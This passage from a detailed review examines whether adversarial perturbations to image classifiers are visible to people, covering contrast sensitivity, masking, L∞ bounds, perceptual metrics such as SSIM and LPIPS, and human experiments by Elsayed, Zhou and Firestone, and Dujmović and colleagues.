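| 1 | 1.0% | 14 times threshold | 1.7 times |
| 3 (the peak) | 0.75% | 18 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 1.9% | 7 times | 0.9 times |
| 16 | 6.8% | 2 times | 0.25 times |
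| 20 | 17.5% | 0.8 times | 0.1 times |

On plain grey, people should easily see a coarse ±8/255 pattern and miss a very fine one. According to the formula, the pattern becomes invisible at about 19 cycles per degree. But the formula probably underestimates sensitivity to fine patterns, because its threshold reaches 100% contrast at 27 cycles per degree, while the measured limit is 47. If log sensitivity falls in a straight line from the formula's value at 10 cycles per degree to the measured limit, the pattern stays visible up to about 28 cycles per degree.

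A perturbation's place in the table depends on how large the image appears. If a 224-pixel image spans 8 degrees, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has 14 cycles per degree, and an amplitude of ±8/255 is about three times the threshold. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk give the example of a tablet that has 65 pixels per degree when viewed from 35 cm. At its native size on that screen, the same image is only 3.4 degrees wide, and the pattern has about 32 cycles per degree and should be invisible. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide. When it is enlarged to 8 degrees, it can't contain stripes finer than 2 cycles per degree, which is close to the frequency at which people are most sensitive.

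Real perturbations are harder to see than stripes because they spread their contrast over many frequencies. If each pixel changes by ±8/255 with a random sign, only about 15% of the energy lies between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The contrast in that range is about 5%, still well above the threshold on a plain background. Below 7 cycles per image, the contrast is less than 1%.

### Away from the centre of gaze

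Vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk found that the resolution limit for black-and-white patterns was 2.3 times lower at 10 degrees from the centre, and that their median observer could resolve only 22 pixels per degree at 20 degrees. For colour patterns, the limit fell nearly fivefold by 10 degrees. Kwak and colleagues also report that contrast sensitivity generally falls farther out and peaks at coarser patterns. These may be best-case figures, because participants in such experiments attend closely to the periphery, as *Towards Attention-aware Foveated Rendering* (2023) points out. A standard image classifier, by contrast, processes the corners of an image as precisely as the middle.

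This could hide a perturbation in a large scene, especially during a flash too brief for the eyes to move. It explains little when a person looks directly at a small photograph. The edge of an 8-degree image is only 4 degrees from its centre. At that distance, the same measurements suggest a limit of about 31 cycles per degree, more than twice what the 224-pixel image can contain. With unlimited time, a person can also look straight at any part of the picture.

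### Hiding a change in texture

The calculation for plain grey does not account for the photograph's own patterns, which make an added pattern harder to see. This effect, called masking, is strongest when the two patterns have similar spatial frequencies. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* describes an experiment in which observers looked for edges in different kinds of noise, and noise hid an edge best when its frequencies matched the edge's. Faint grain is therefore harder to see in grass or fur, which has fine detail of its own, than against a clear sky.

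Engineers who compress or watermark images estimate how large a change each pixel can hide. One formula, in *GreedyFool* (2020), depends on local brightness and gives a threshold of 20 steps out of 255 in black areas, 3 in mid-grey ones and 6 in white ones. By this estimate, a change of 8 steps is visible on mid-grey and white but not where pixel values are below about 63. Another formula, from *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity*, depends on how much the surrounding pixels vary. The masking it predicts is zero in a uniform region and grows with the variation, but more and more slowly. Pixels also vary a lot around strong edges, but people notice distortions there more readily than in texture, so *A JND-Based Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding* treats edges separately.

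The L∞ bound permits the same change in a blank wall as in a hedge, where texture hides more of it. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) criticises the usual 8/255 limit for that reason. Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually noticed changes at that limit, although feathers and leaves must have hidden part of them. People often see a perturbation and still recognise the object, so invisibility can't fully explain human robustness.

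### Noise inside the visual system

A contrast threshold is not a sharp line. Neural responses vary even when the image stays the same, and *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* explains how this internal noise limits the detection of weak signals. Researchers estimate its strength by adding noise to the display. In the simplest model, the threshold contrast $c$ follows

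$$c^2 = k^2\left(\sigma_{\text{int}}^2+\sigma_{\text{ext}}^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{int}}$ is the internal noise, $\sigma_{\text{ext}}$ is the noise on the screen and $k$ is a constant. Weak external noise makes almost no difference. Once it exceeds the internal noise, the threshold rises in proportion to it, and the bend in the curve shows how strong the internal noise is.

Internal noise can make a perturbation undetectable on any single viewing without removing its effect. Suppose a faint pattern shifts the average neural response by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, which vision scientists write as $d'=0.1$. A person asked which of two images contains the pattern will be right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or 52.8%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person would feel they were guessing, but an experimenter with a few thousand trials could distinguish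 this from 50%. Perturbations too faint for people to notice could bias how they categorize images in the same way.

Noise alone is also a weak explanation for robustness, because Goodfellow and colleagues' network gained little from training on random noise. Some engineers have nevertheless built networks that imitate the early stages of human vision, including their noise.

### The frequencies that matter for recognition

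People might also see a perturbation clearly but not use that part of the image to recognise the object. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this with critical-band masking in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20% and added random noise confined to one band of spatial frequencies. The bands where noise ruins recognition are the ones the observer needs to recognise the object.

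The experiment used noise in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), at four strengths. Fourteen people each sorted about 1,000 images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "clock", with unlimited time. The researchers gave 76 networks the same task. For each band, they found the noise strength that lowered accuracy to 50%, and they fitted a bell curve to the results.

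Noise disrupted people only in a narrow range centred on about 40 cycles per image. The fitted width was 1.00 octave (roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image), similar to earlier measurements for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bands were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, so both coarser and finer noise could disrupt them while leaving people unaffected. This offers a direct explanation of why a person can see a perturbation and keep the same answer, although the experiment used random noise, not adversarial perturbations.

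The estimate of exactly one octave is less certain than it looks, because the width of the fitted human curve depends on just two of the seven measurements. The curve is at half its height at 28 and 56 cycles per image and almost zero in the other bands. Fitting each person separately gave an average of 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. The networks had wider bands than people by either estimate.

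The narrow band applies to naming objects, but not to every visual task. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* found that blurring made it harder for people to tell natural textures from noise. Fine detail therefore reaches the brain, and people use it when the task requires it.

Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training widens a network's band, though it might be expected to narrow it. Among robust networks, those with wider bands withstood attacks better. Width, centre frequency and overall sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the variation in these networks' accuracy under attack. Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower bands were more accurate under attack. The researchers suggest that narrowing a network's band to match the human one might make it more robust.

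The evidence on adversarial training has several weaknesses. The main attack allowed changes of 0.1, or about 25/255, but when the limit was 4/255, the link between width and robustness disappeared among the robust networks. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the weaker attack, which even lightly trained networks could resist. The trend also comes mostly from networks trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 or less, which is smaller than a change of 1/255 in every value. An appendix lists the networks trained at budgets of 1, 3 and 5 among those that couldn't take the test because they named fewer than half the low-contrast images even without noise, although the main text describes the one trained at 1 as having the widest band. The band also didn't widen steadily with the training budget. In the table of fitted curves, its width falls from about 4.5 octaves without adversarial training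 to 3.9 at a budget of 0.05, then rises to 6.4 at 0.25.

Still, these networks became more robust without developing a human-like band, so at least modest robustness doesn't require a narrow band. These correlations can't show whether having one would make networks more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines the relationship in networks guided by brain data.

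### Are adversarial perturbations just high-frequency noise?

*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) helped to establish a popular explanation that networks exploit fine detail people can't see. As the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) summarises it, people classify images mostly by their coarse content while networks use both coarse and fine content, so an attacker can hide a perturbation in the fine part. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that the small filters convolutional networks use to scan an image push them towards learning high-frequency (fine-grained) features, which then produce high-frequency perturbations.

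Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that this pattern depends heavily on the dataset. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most influenced a network's output, and also ran PGD with the perturbation restricted to one frequency at a time. High frequencies were the most effective against ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, while low to middle frequencies had the most influence on networks trained on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The difference remained when they used another architecture or an L2 attack. It also remained when they shrank the ImageNet photographs, so image size alone doesn't explain it.

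The networks also differed in how much they relied on coarse content. Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images and tested the resulting networks on normal ones. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 network's weak point from high frequencies to low ones, but on the other two datasets it improved robustness across the whole range. Much of the support for the high-frequency explanation came from experiments on CIFAR-10, the dataset that explanation fits best.

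Which frequencies matter depends on the network as well as the data. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that convolutional networks were fooled by the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation, while transformers, a newer architecture that compares patches across the whole image, were fooled by the low and middle ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network did. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested attacks at 8/255 on models that answer questions about pictures. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, and those restricted to high frequencies succeeded 82% of the time.

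Low-frequency perturbations are a problem for explanations based on eyesight, because people see coarse patterns well. Maiya and colleagues print ImageNet photographs with low-frequency perturbations that they consider imperceptible, but they did not test this on participants. The CIFAR-10 results do not fully fit the eyesight explanation either. "High frequency" there means high for a 32-pixel image, which can hold at most 16 cycles from side to side. That is coarser than the band people use to recognise ImageNet photographs. When the image is displayed large enough for a person to make out the object, the perturbation is easily coarse enough to see.

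## How well an L∞ bound tracks what people can see

An L∞ bound sets the same limit on the change to every pixel value, although the visibility of a change also depends on its spatial frequency, the texture around it and where the person is looking. Researchers adopted the bound largely because it is easy to work with, and its defenders don't present it as a model of perception.

### Why researchers use the bound

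An L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, which keeps PGD's projection step simple and gives an exact formula for the worst perturbation of a linear classifier. It also helps with proving robustness, because a program can compute lower and upper bounds on a network's values layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, no attack within the budget can succeed.

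A shared bound also makes results comparable. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, repeats a complaint that an earlier benchmark tested defences under threat models they were not trained for and used perturbations that were too large.

Researchers also used pixel norms partly out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with L∞, L2 or a related norm. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

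The main argument for using these norms appears in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. It acknowledges that a network that withstands norm-bounded attacks may still fail against realistic ones, but argues that a network that can't withstand them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. *RobustBench* likewise calls robustness to norm-bounded attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

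The argument requires every perturbation inside the L∞ bound to leave the object recognisable, because otherwise a model that changes its label might not be making a mistake. But the bound doesn't have to include every change that people overlook.

### Large changes that people overlook

Many harmless changes fall outside the bound. A person would hardly notice if a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, but a pixel next to a sharp black-and-white edge could change by 255/255. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two slightly rotated or shifted 32×32 images that fooled networks. In each image, at least one value had changed by 0.87 or more (about 222/255), compared with the customary limit of 8/255. The L2 distance was at least 15.8, whereas changing every value by 8/255 in an image of that size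 gives 1.7.

These cases matter because adversarial training against L∞ perturbations doesn't cover them. Robust networks still make mistakes on small rotations and shifts, according to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). Raising the L∞ limit to 222/255 wouldn't help, because it would also let an attacker repaint most of the picture.

Colour changes can also be large without making people much less likely to prefer an image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports how often people preferred an adversarial image, where 50% would mean no preference. When the average L∞ size of ordinary pixel noise rose from 0.21 to about 0.35, the preference rate fell from 49.7% to 33.2%. For the cAdv attack, which recolours parts of the image, the rate fell only from 47.6% to 43.7% at larger sizes, and the difference was not significant.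 However, preference is an indirect measure of visibility, and a later study of the same attack reached a very different result.

### Visible changes inside the bound

Two changes of equal L∞ size can also differ greatly in visibility. Sen and colleagues showed online participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. They pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks. In most conditions, the change moved the chosen pixel values towards mid-grey by equal amounts. The table gives some of the median levels at which people noticed the change.

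| Photograph | What changed | Level noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | Every value, by the fast gradient sign method | about 4/255 on average |
| Panda | A central square of 101×101 pixels | 6/255 |
| Panda | Every value, towards mid-grey | 9.5/255 |
| Cat | A central square of 101×101 pixels | 12/255 |
| Cat | A central patch of 8×12 pixels | 35/255 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37/255 |
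| Cat | 288 red values scattered at random | 62/255 |

At 8/255, the typical participant would notice the gradient attack on the panda but not the shift of the whole picture towards mid-grey.

The two sets of red values count against every norm of this type, not just L∞. The general p-norm of a perturbation δ is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

If $s$ values each change by $a$, the $L_p$ norm of the change is $a\,s^{1/p}$, and L∞, the limiting case, gives $a$. Two changes with the same $s$ and $a$ therefore have the same size for every $p$. Any such norm predicts that people will notice changes to both sets of 288 red values at the same level, but they noticed the changes around the eyes at a much lower level. The norm with $p=3$ fitted the data best among the measures tested, though it left a lot of variation unexplained. One clear counterexample is enough to reject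 a claim about all images, but three photographs are too few to establish a general replacement for L∞.

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) introduces a database of people's ratings of adversarial images and reports that Lp norms such as L∞ do not correlate with human judgement. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that these norms give edges and salient regions no more weight than other pixels.

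Sharif and colleagues tested whether a perturbation within a norm bound could make people name a different object. They asked 399 people to label 25 small images each, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images perturbed to fool a network, and a third saw images with perturbations of similar norm designed to mislead people as well. The networks were the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Mądry and colleagues had trained.

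For the test of L0, which counts the changed pixels, a team member edited the digits by hand for the third group. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used gradient attacks and a measure called structural similarity. They kept similarity to the original high in images for the second group and low in images for the third.

| Norm and size | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to mislead people too |
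|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1, about 25/255 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the average shares of correct answers. The difference between the last two columns shows that the norm doesn't determine whether people still recognise the object. The defenders' argument is weaker at an L∞ size of 0.1, because a network that changes its label may be giving the same answer as most people.

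However, 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The L2 distance of 6 is also large, equivalent to changing every value by about 28/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, so their experiment does not show that 8/255 is too generous for this purpose. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also found changes within L0 and L∞ bounds that altered which MNIST digit people saw.

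### Measures meant to follow perception

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of two images by their average brightness, contrast and pattern. For an original window $x$ and its altered version $y$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}.$$

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ the standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows vary together. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical images score 1.

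Unlike L∞, SSIM accounts for masking by texture. If noise randomly moves each pixel value up or down by 8 steps, SSIM with the usual constants is about 0.98 in a textured window whose original values have a standard deviation of 40 steps, but about 0.59 in a smooth window with a standard deviation of 4.

But SSIM compares the windows position by position, so it also penalises small movements. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between a horse photograph and its slightly rotated or shifted version. The score can also stay high when the content changes. When they put one actor's face on another's portrait, the result scored 0.95 against the original portrait, higher than the 0.87 for the original with noise added.

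Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the activity they produce inside a trained network, such as AlexNet. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives the distance as

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}c_l\,\big\|\hat\phi_l(x)_{h,w}-\hat\phi_l(y)_{h,w}\big\|_2^2 .$$

At each position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, the network produces a list of numbers, $\phi_l$. LPIPS normalises the lists for the two images (the hat marks this step), takes their squared distance and averages it over the layer's $H_l\times W_l$ positions. It then adds up these averages across layers, using weights $c_l$ fitted to human similarity judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a version without fitted weights to limit how much an attacker may change an image, and some researchers train networks against such attacks.

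LPIPS penalizes small shifts in an image less than L∞ does. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and 0.006 for saving it as a high-quality JPEG. Some of the perturbations were perceptible on close inspection, so the paper avoids calling them invisible.

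LPIPS and SSIM can disagree sharply. In *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, perturbations at 16/255 averaged 0.24 on LPIPS and 0.63 on SSIM. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a different attack with the same LPIPS but an SSIM of about 0.96. That attack looks very mild by SSIM, but no milder than the one in *RAID* by LPIPS.

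Network-based distances can themselves be attacked. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that adversarial perturbations can fool LPIPS. Sen and colleagues found a related problem when they measured distance in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. For the macaw, a just-noticeable PGD perturbation had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for just-noticeable scattered red dots. They had computed the attack on that same network, which would explain why its activations changed so much.

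Engineers working on compression and watermarking use just-noticeable-difference models, which set a separate limit for each pixel based on local brightness or texture. That limit stays the same whether or not neighbouring pixels change too, so the models don't account for the way people combine evidence over an area. In the cat photograph, participants noticed the large central square at about a third of the level they needed for the small patch inside it, though the larger square may also have included more sensitive pixels.

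*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgements instead of a norm to guide the attack's search for a perturbation. This requires someone to look at many candidate images.

### Testing whether people notice

If no formula is reliable, researchers have to test the finished images on people. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) provide a standard procedure for doing so, designed for unrestricted attacks. These attacks change things like colour or texture without a limit on the pixel norm and are supposed to look natural.

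Participants first take a colour-vision test and must pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. They then rate 106 images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real photographs, 50 are adversarial images and six are attention checks. The original doesn't appear beside the altered version, so the ratings measure whether an image looks modified on its own.

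An attack passes Fazlija and colleagues' statistical test only if there is evidence that the average ratings of real and adversarial images differ by less than 0.2 points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since a study could be too small to detect one. The researchers based the 0.2-point margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied across repeated samples of 50 participants.

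Six attacks were tested on 346 people, and a seventh was later tested on another 50. All the attacks targeted a robust ResNet-50 network trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Several used diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Rating of adversarial images | Rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
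| cAdv | Recolours regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions using typical colours | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Transfer attack from other networks | 4% | −0.52 | 0.49 |

None of the seven passed. The smallest gap was about 1.0 point, five times the margin, so a somewhat looser margin wouldn't have changed the outcome. The two attacks that people found least suspicious were also the least successful against the network.

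The cAdv result contrasts with the earlier preference study, in which people seemed to tolerate its changes. The new participants were looking for modifications, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust target may force attacks to make more obvious changes. The study did not include an L∞-bounded attack, so it can't show whether one at 4/255 or 8/255 would have gone unnoticed. It does show that claims of invisibility for attacks without a norm bound need their own evidence.

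Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with 15 measures that use the original image, including SSIM and LPIPS, for each of the first six attacks. TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, did best overall, but its rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.46 for SemanticAdv to −0.06 for cAdv. SSIM's correlation for SemanticAdv was only 0.07, and LPIPS was not the best measure for any attack.

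Some of these correlations are low partly because the ratings are sparse. For Natural Color Fool, participants gave about 3,050 ratings to 1,839 adversarial images, fewer than two per image. But sparse ratings can't fully explain the low correlations, since AdvPP images had about ten ratings each and the best measure still reached a correlation of only 0.10. The task also puts the formulas at a disadvantage, because they measure the difference from an original that participants may never have seen. But even when people ranked images by similarity, existing measures agreed with them only moderately, according to a study of AI-generated images cited in *CLPIPS* (2026).

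### Whether attackers need to hide

All these measures assume that an attacker wants to avoid notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues argue that this is seldom a strict requirement. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping or a border as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch, provided it carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone may be able to show its camera anything.

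They also question the common example of an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. An attacker could simply cover the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works whatever network the car uses. Signs fall down in storms too, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones anyway. On this view, a defence that resists tiny perturbations but makes a network slightly worse at recognising ordinary signs could do more harm than good.

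Gilmer and colleagues direct this criticism at papers that claim to improve security. They exempt research on generalisation or on imitating biological vision, where a perturbation can be informative even if no attacker would use it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* replies that a well-defined problem helps researchers build strong defences, even if it leaves out many real attacks. This argument is convincing for the illegal stream. A streamer who can make any change that viewers will tolerate can also make a perturbation of 8/255, so a filter that fails within the L∞ bound is vulnerable to that streamer. The argument is less convincing for the stop sign, because someone with paint or stickers can't set each pixel value in the car's camera. High robust accuracy within the bound doesn't show that either system is secure, since the streamer can still crop the picture and a vandal can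 still knock over the sign.

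## Experiments showing people perturbations made on ordinary networks

People usually give a perturbed photograph the same name as the clean one, so researchers have looked for subtler effects using tasks in which even a small influence could change the answer. They have flashed images too briefly for people to be certain what they saw, asked people to guess which label a network chose, and asked which of two nearly identical pictures looks more like a cat.

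### Brief flashes

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed each image to interrupt further processing, and participants classified the image by pressing one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes at this speed even on clean images, so the experiment can detect a small change in accuracy. The short exposure also gives the brain little time to send signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones, and the attacked networks had no such feedback.

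The images came from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. To find perturbations that would transfer, the researchers attacked ten networks together. They combined the networks' probabilities for a class $y$ as

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log P_k(y\mid x)\Big).$$

The combined value is a geometric mean, so one network that gives the target class a very low probability lowers it sharply, and the attack has to work on all ten. The researchers also put a layer in front of the networks that blurs an image more towards its edges, based on measurements of macaque vision. The blur kept the attack from relying on detail that the eye would lose. The perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks outside the group.

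Participants saw clean images, images perturbed by 32/255 towards the other class in the pair, and images with the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping preserves the perturbation's strength and texture but destroys its alignment with the photograph. Flipped perturbations changed the two outside networks' labels on at most 1.5% of images. If people made errors only because noise of this strength makes images harder to see, upright and flipped perturbations would cause about the same number of errors.

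The aligned version caused more errors than the flipped version. In the supplement, Elsayed and colleagues report that 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the aligned version on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran and colleagues later reported the same data as Experiment 1 and put the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their calculation seems to treat the 91 averages as independent, although they come from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

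The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that the perturbation just makes the animal harder to recognize. A perturbation aligned with the photograph may damage the edges and textures that distinguish a dog from a cat, while an upside-down one damages whatever lies beneath it. With only two buttons, some people who can't make out the dog will press "cat" even if nothing in the picture looks like a cat.

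Elsayed and colleagues also included pictures for which neither button was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed by 40/255 towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Damage to the image alone would give participants no reason to choose "dog" over "cat". Participants nevertheless chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups, most often in the spider and snake group. The bias was significant in their faster responses but not in their slower ones. The bias is better evidence than the error rates that the perturbation carried something specific to the target class.

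Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people who have little time but not people who have plenty. They suggested that feedback within the visual system might make people more robust, or that people might still be vulnerable with unlimited time, but to different perturbations that an attack on networks without feedback would not produce. Their evidence about long viewing was mostly informal. In the best-known example, a spider that people mistook for a snake, four of the six people who briefly saw the perturbed picture called it a snake, as did one of the four who briefly saw the clean one. The evidence about longer viewing of this picture came from a survey of 13 people.

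Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 online participants unlimited time to classify the cat and dog images. The error rate was 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the control. This 4.6-point difference is within the range found with brief flashes, so the short exposure may matter less than the original paper suggested. They accept that obscured detail may explain part of the result with both brief and unlimited viewing.

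### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone told online participants that a machine had given some surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers. Most of the eight experiments used nonsense images, which a network labels with high confidence even though they show no real object. An evolutionary algorithm had produced them by repeatedly altering patterns and keeping those that a network labelled most confidently. One is a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel".

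The other experiments started from recognisable objects. In one, Zhou and Firestone reused Papernot and colleagues' altered handwritten digits and asked participants which other digit the machine had classified each one as. Another used photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and the last used computer-rendered objects, such as an orange, covered in a texture that made a network misclassify them from several angles.

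Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed their data and calculated how often the average participant matched the network. The table gives both figures.

| Images | Choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
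|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 nonsense patterns | The network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | The network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, guessing the network's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 patterns like television static | Which of the eight matches a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
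| 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | The network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | The network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A participant who guesses blindly on 48 images gets one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. Blind guessers would get two or more matches 26.4% of the time and exactly one 37.2% of the time, so 45% of them would count as agreeing (26.4% plus half of 37.2%). The reported 88% and 90% are well above that, but none of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the network on even half the images.

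Dujmović and colleagues accept that the count reasonably shows that agreement exceeds chance. Zhou and Firestone chose it because raw accuracy also depends on attention and motivation. Those factors could lower the average, but they can't explain why agreement varied so much between images. Some nonsense patterns, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like the object the label names. On 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. On average, the network's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular among participants.

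Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude clues, such as colour or curvature, to eliminate unlikely labels. Their first experiment tested this on ten of the nonsense patterns, each with four possible labels. When the other three labels were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared a visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network's confidence in its labels exceeded 99%, even though the alternatives were also available to it.

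A network's high confidence in a label is, on its own, weak evidence that it differs from people. Softmax, the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities, can turn a moderate lead in score into a probability close to 1, and Zhou and Firestone point out that applying it to participants' votes could also produce high confidence. But softmax doesn't explain why people often chose a different label from the network's when plausible alternatives were available. That finding would be stronger evidence of a difference if the alternatives had not been hand-picked to tempt people.

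In the second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues changed the pictures instead of the labels. They asked 100 people which of five nonsense patterns for the same class looked most and least like it, then tested new participants on the patterns chosen as best and worst. Agreement with the network was far above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst. This difference is partly a result of the selection, since people had picked the patterns by their resemblance to the class. Still, the network labelled both sets with equal confidence, so its confidence didn't predict whether a person would see any likeness.

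Agreement also depended on how the pattern was made. In the third experiment, participants chose from ten labels. They matched the network on 26% of patterns made for ImageNet networks, but were close to the 10% chance level on patterns made for a network trained on handwritten digits. In the fourth, the researchers generated their own static-like images and asked which of three belonged to a given class. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance agreement with all eight of their static images, so results from one kind of nonsense image don't carry over even to similar-looking ones.

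In their fifth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 adversarial images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. They chose such images because some adversarial images fool only the network they were made for, and a person's failure to see the intended class in those would reveal little about human vision. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the networks well above chance, but when the alternatives were tempting, agreement fell below chance. With tempting alternatives, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. People agreed with each other more than with the networks.

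Zhou and Firestone showed that networks' labels for strange images aren't arbitrary, since people can often see something in the image that fits the label. They compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud. A person can say the cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label. Dujmović and colleagues showed that the resemblance is often too loose to identify one class, and that for some kinds of image there is no resemblance.

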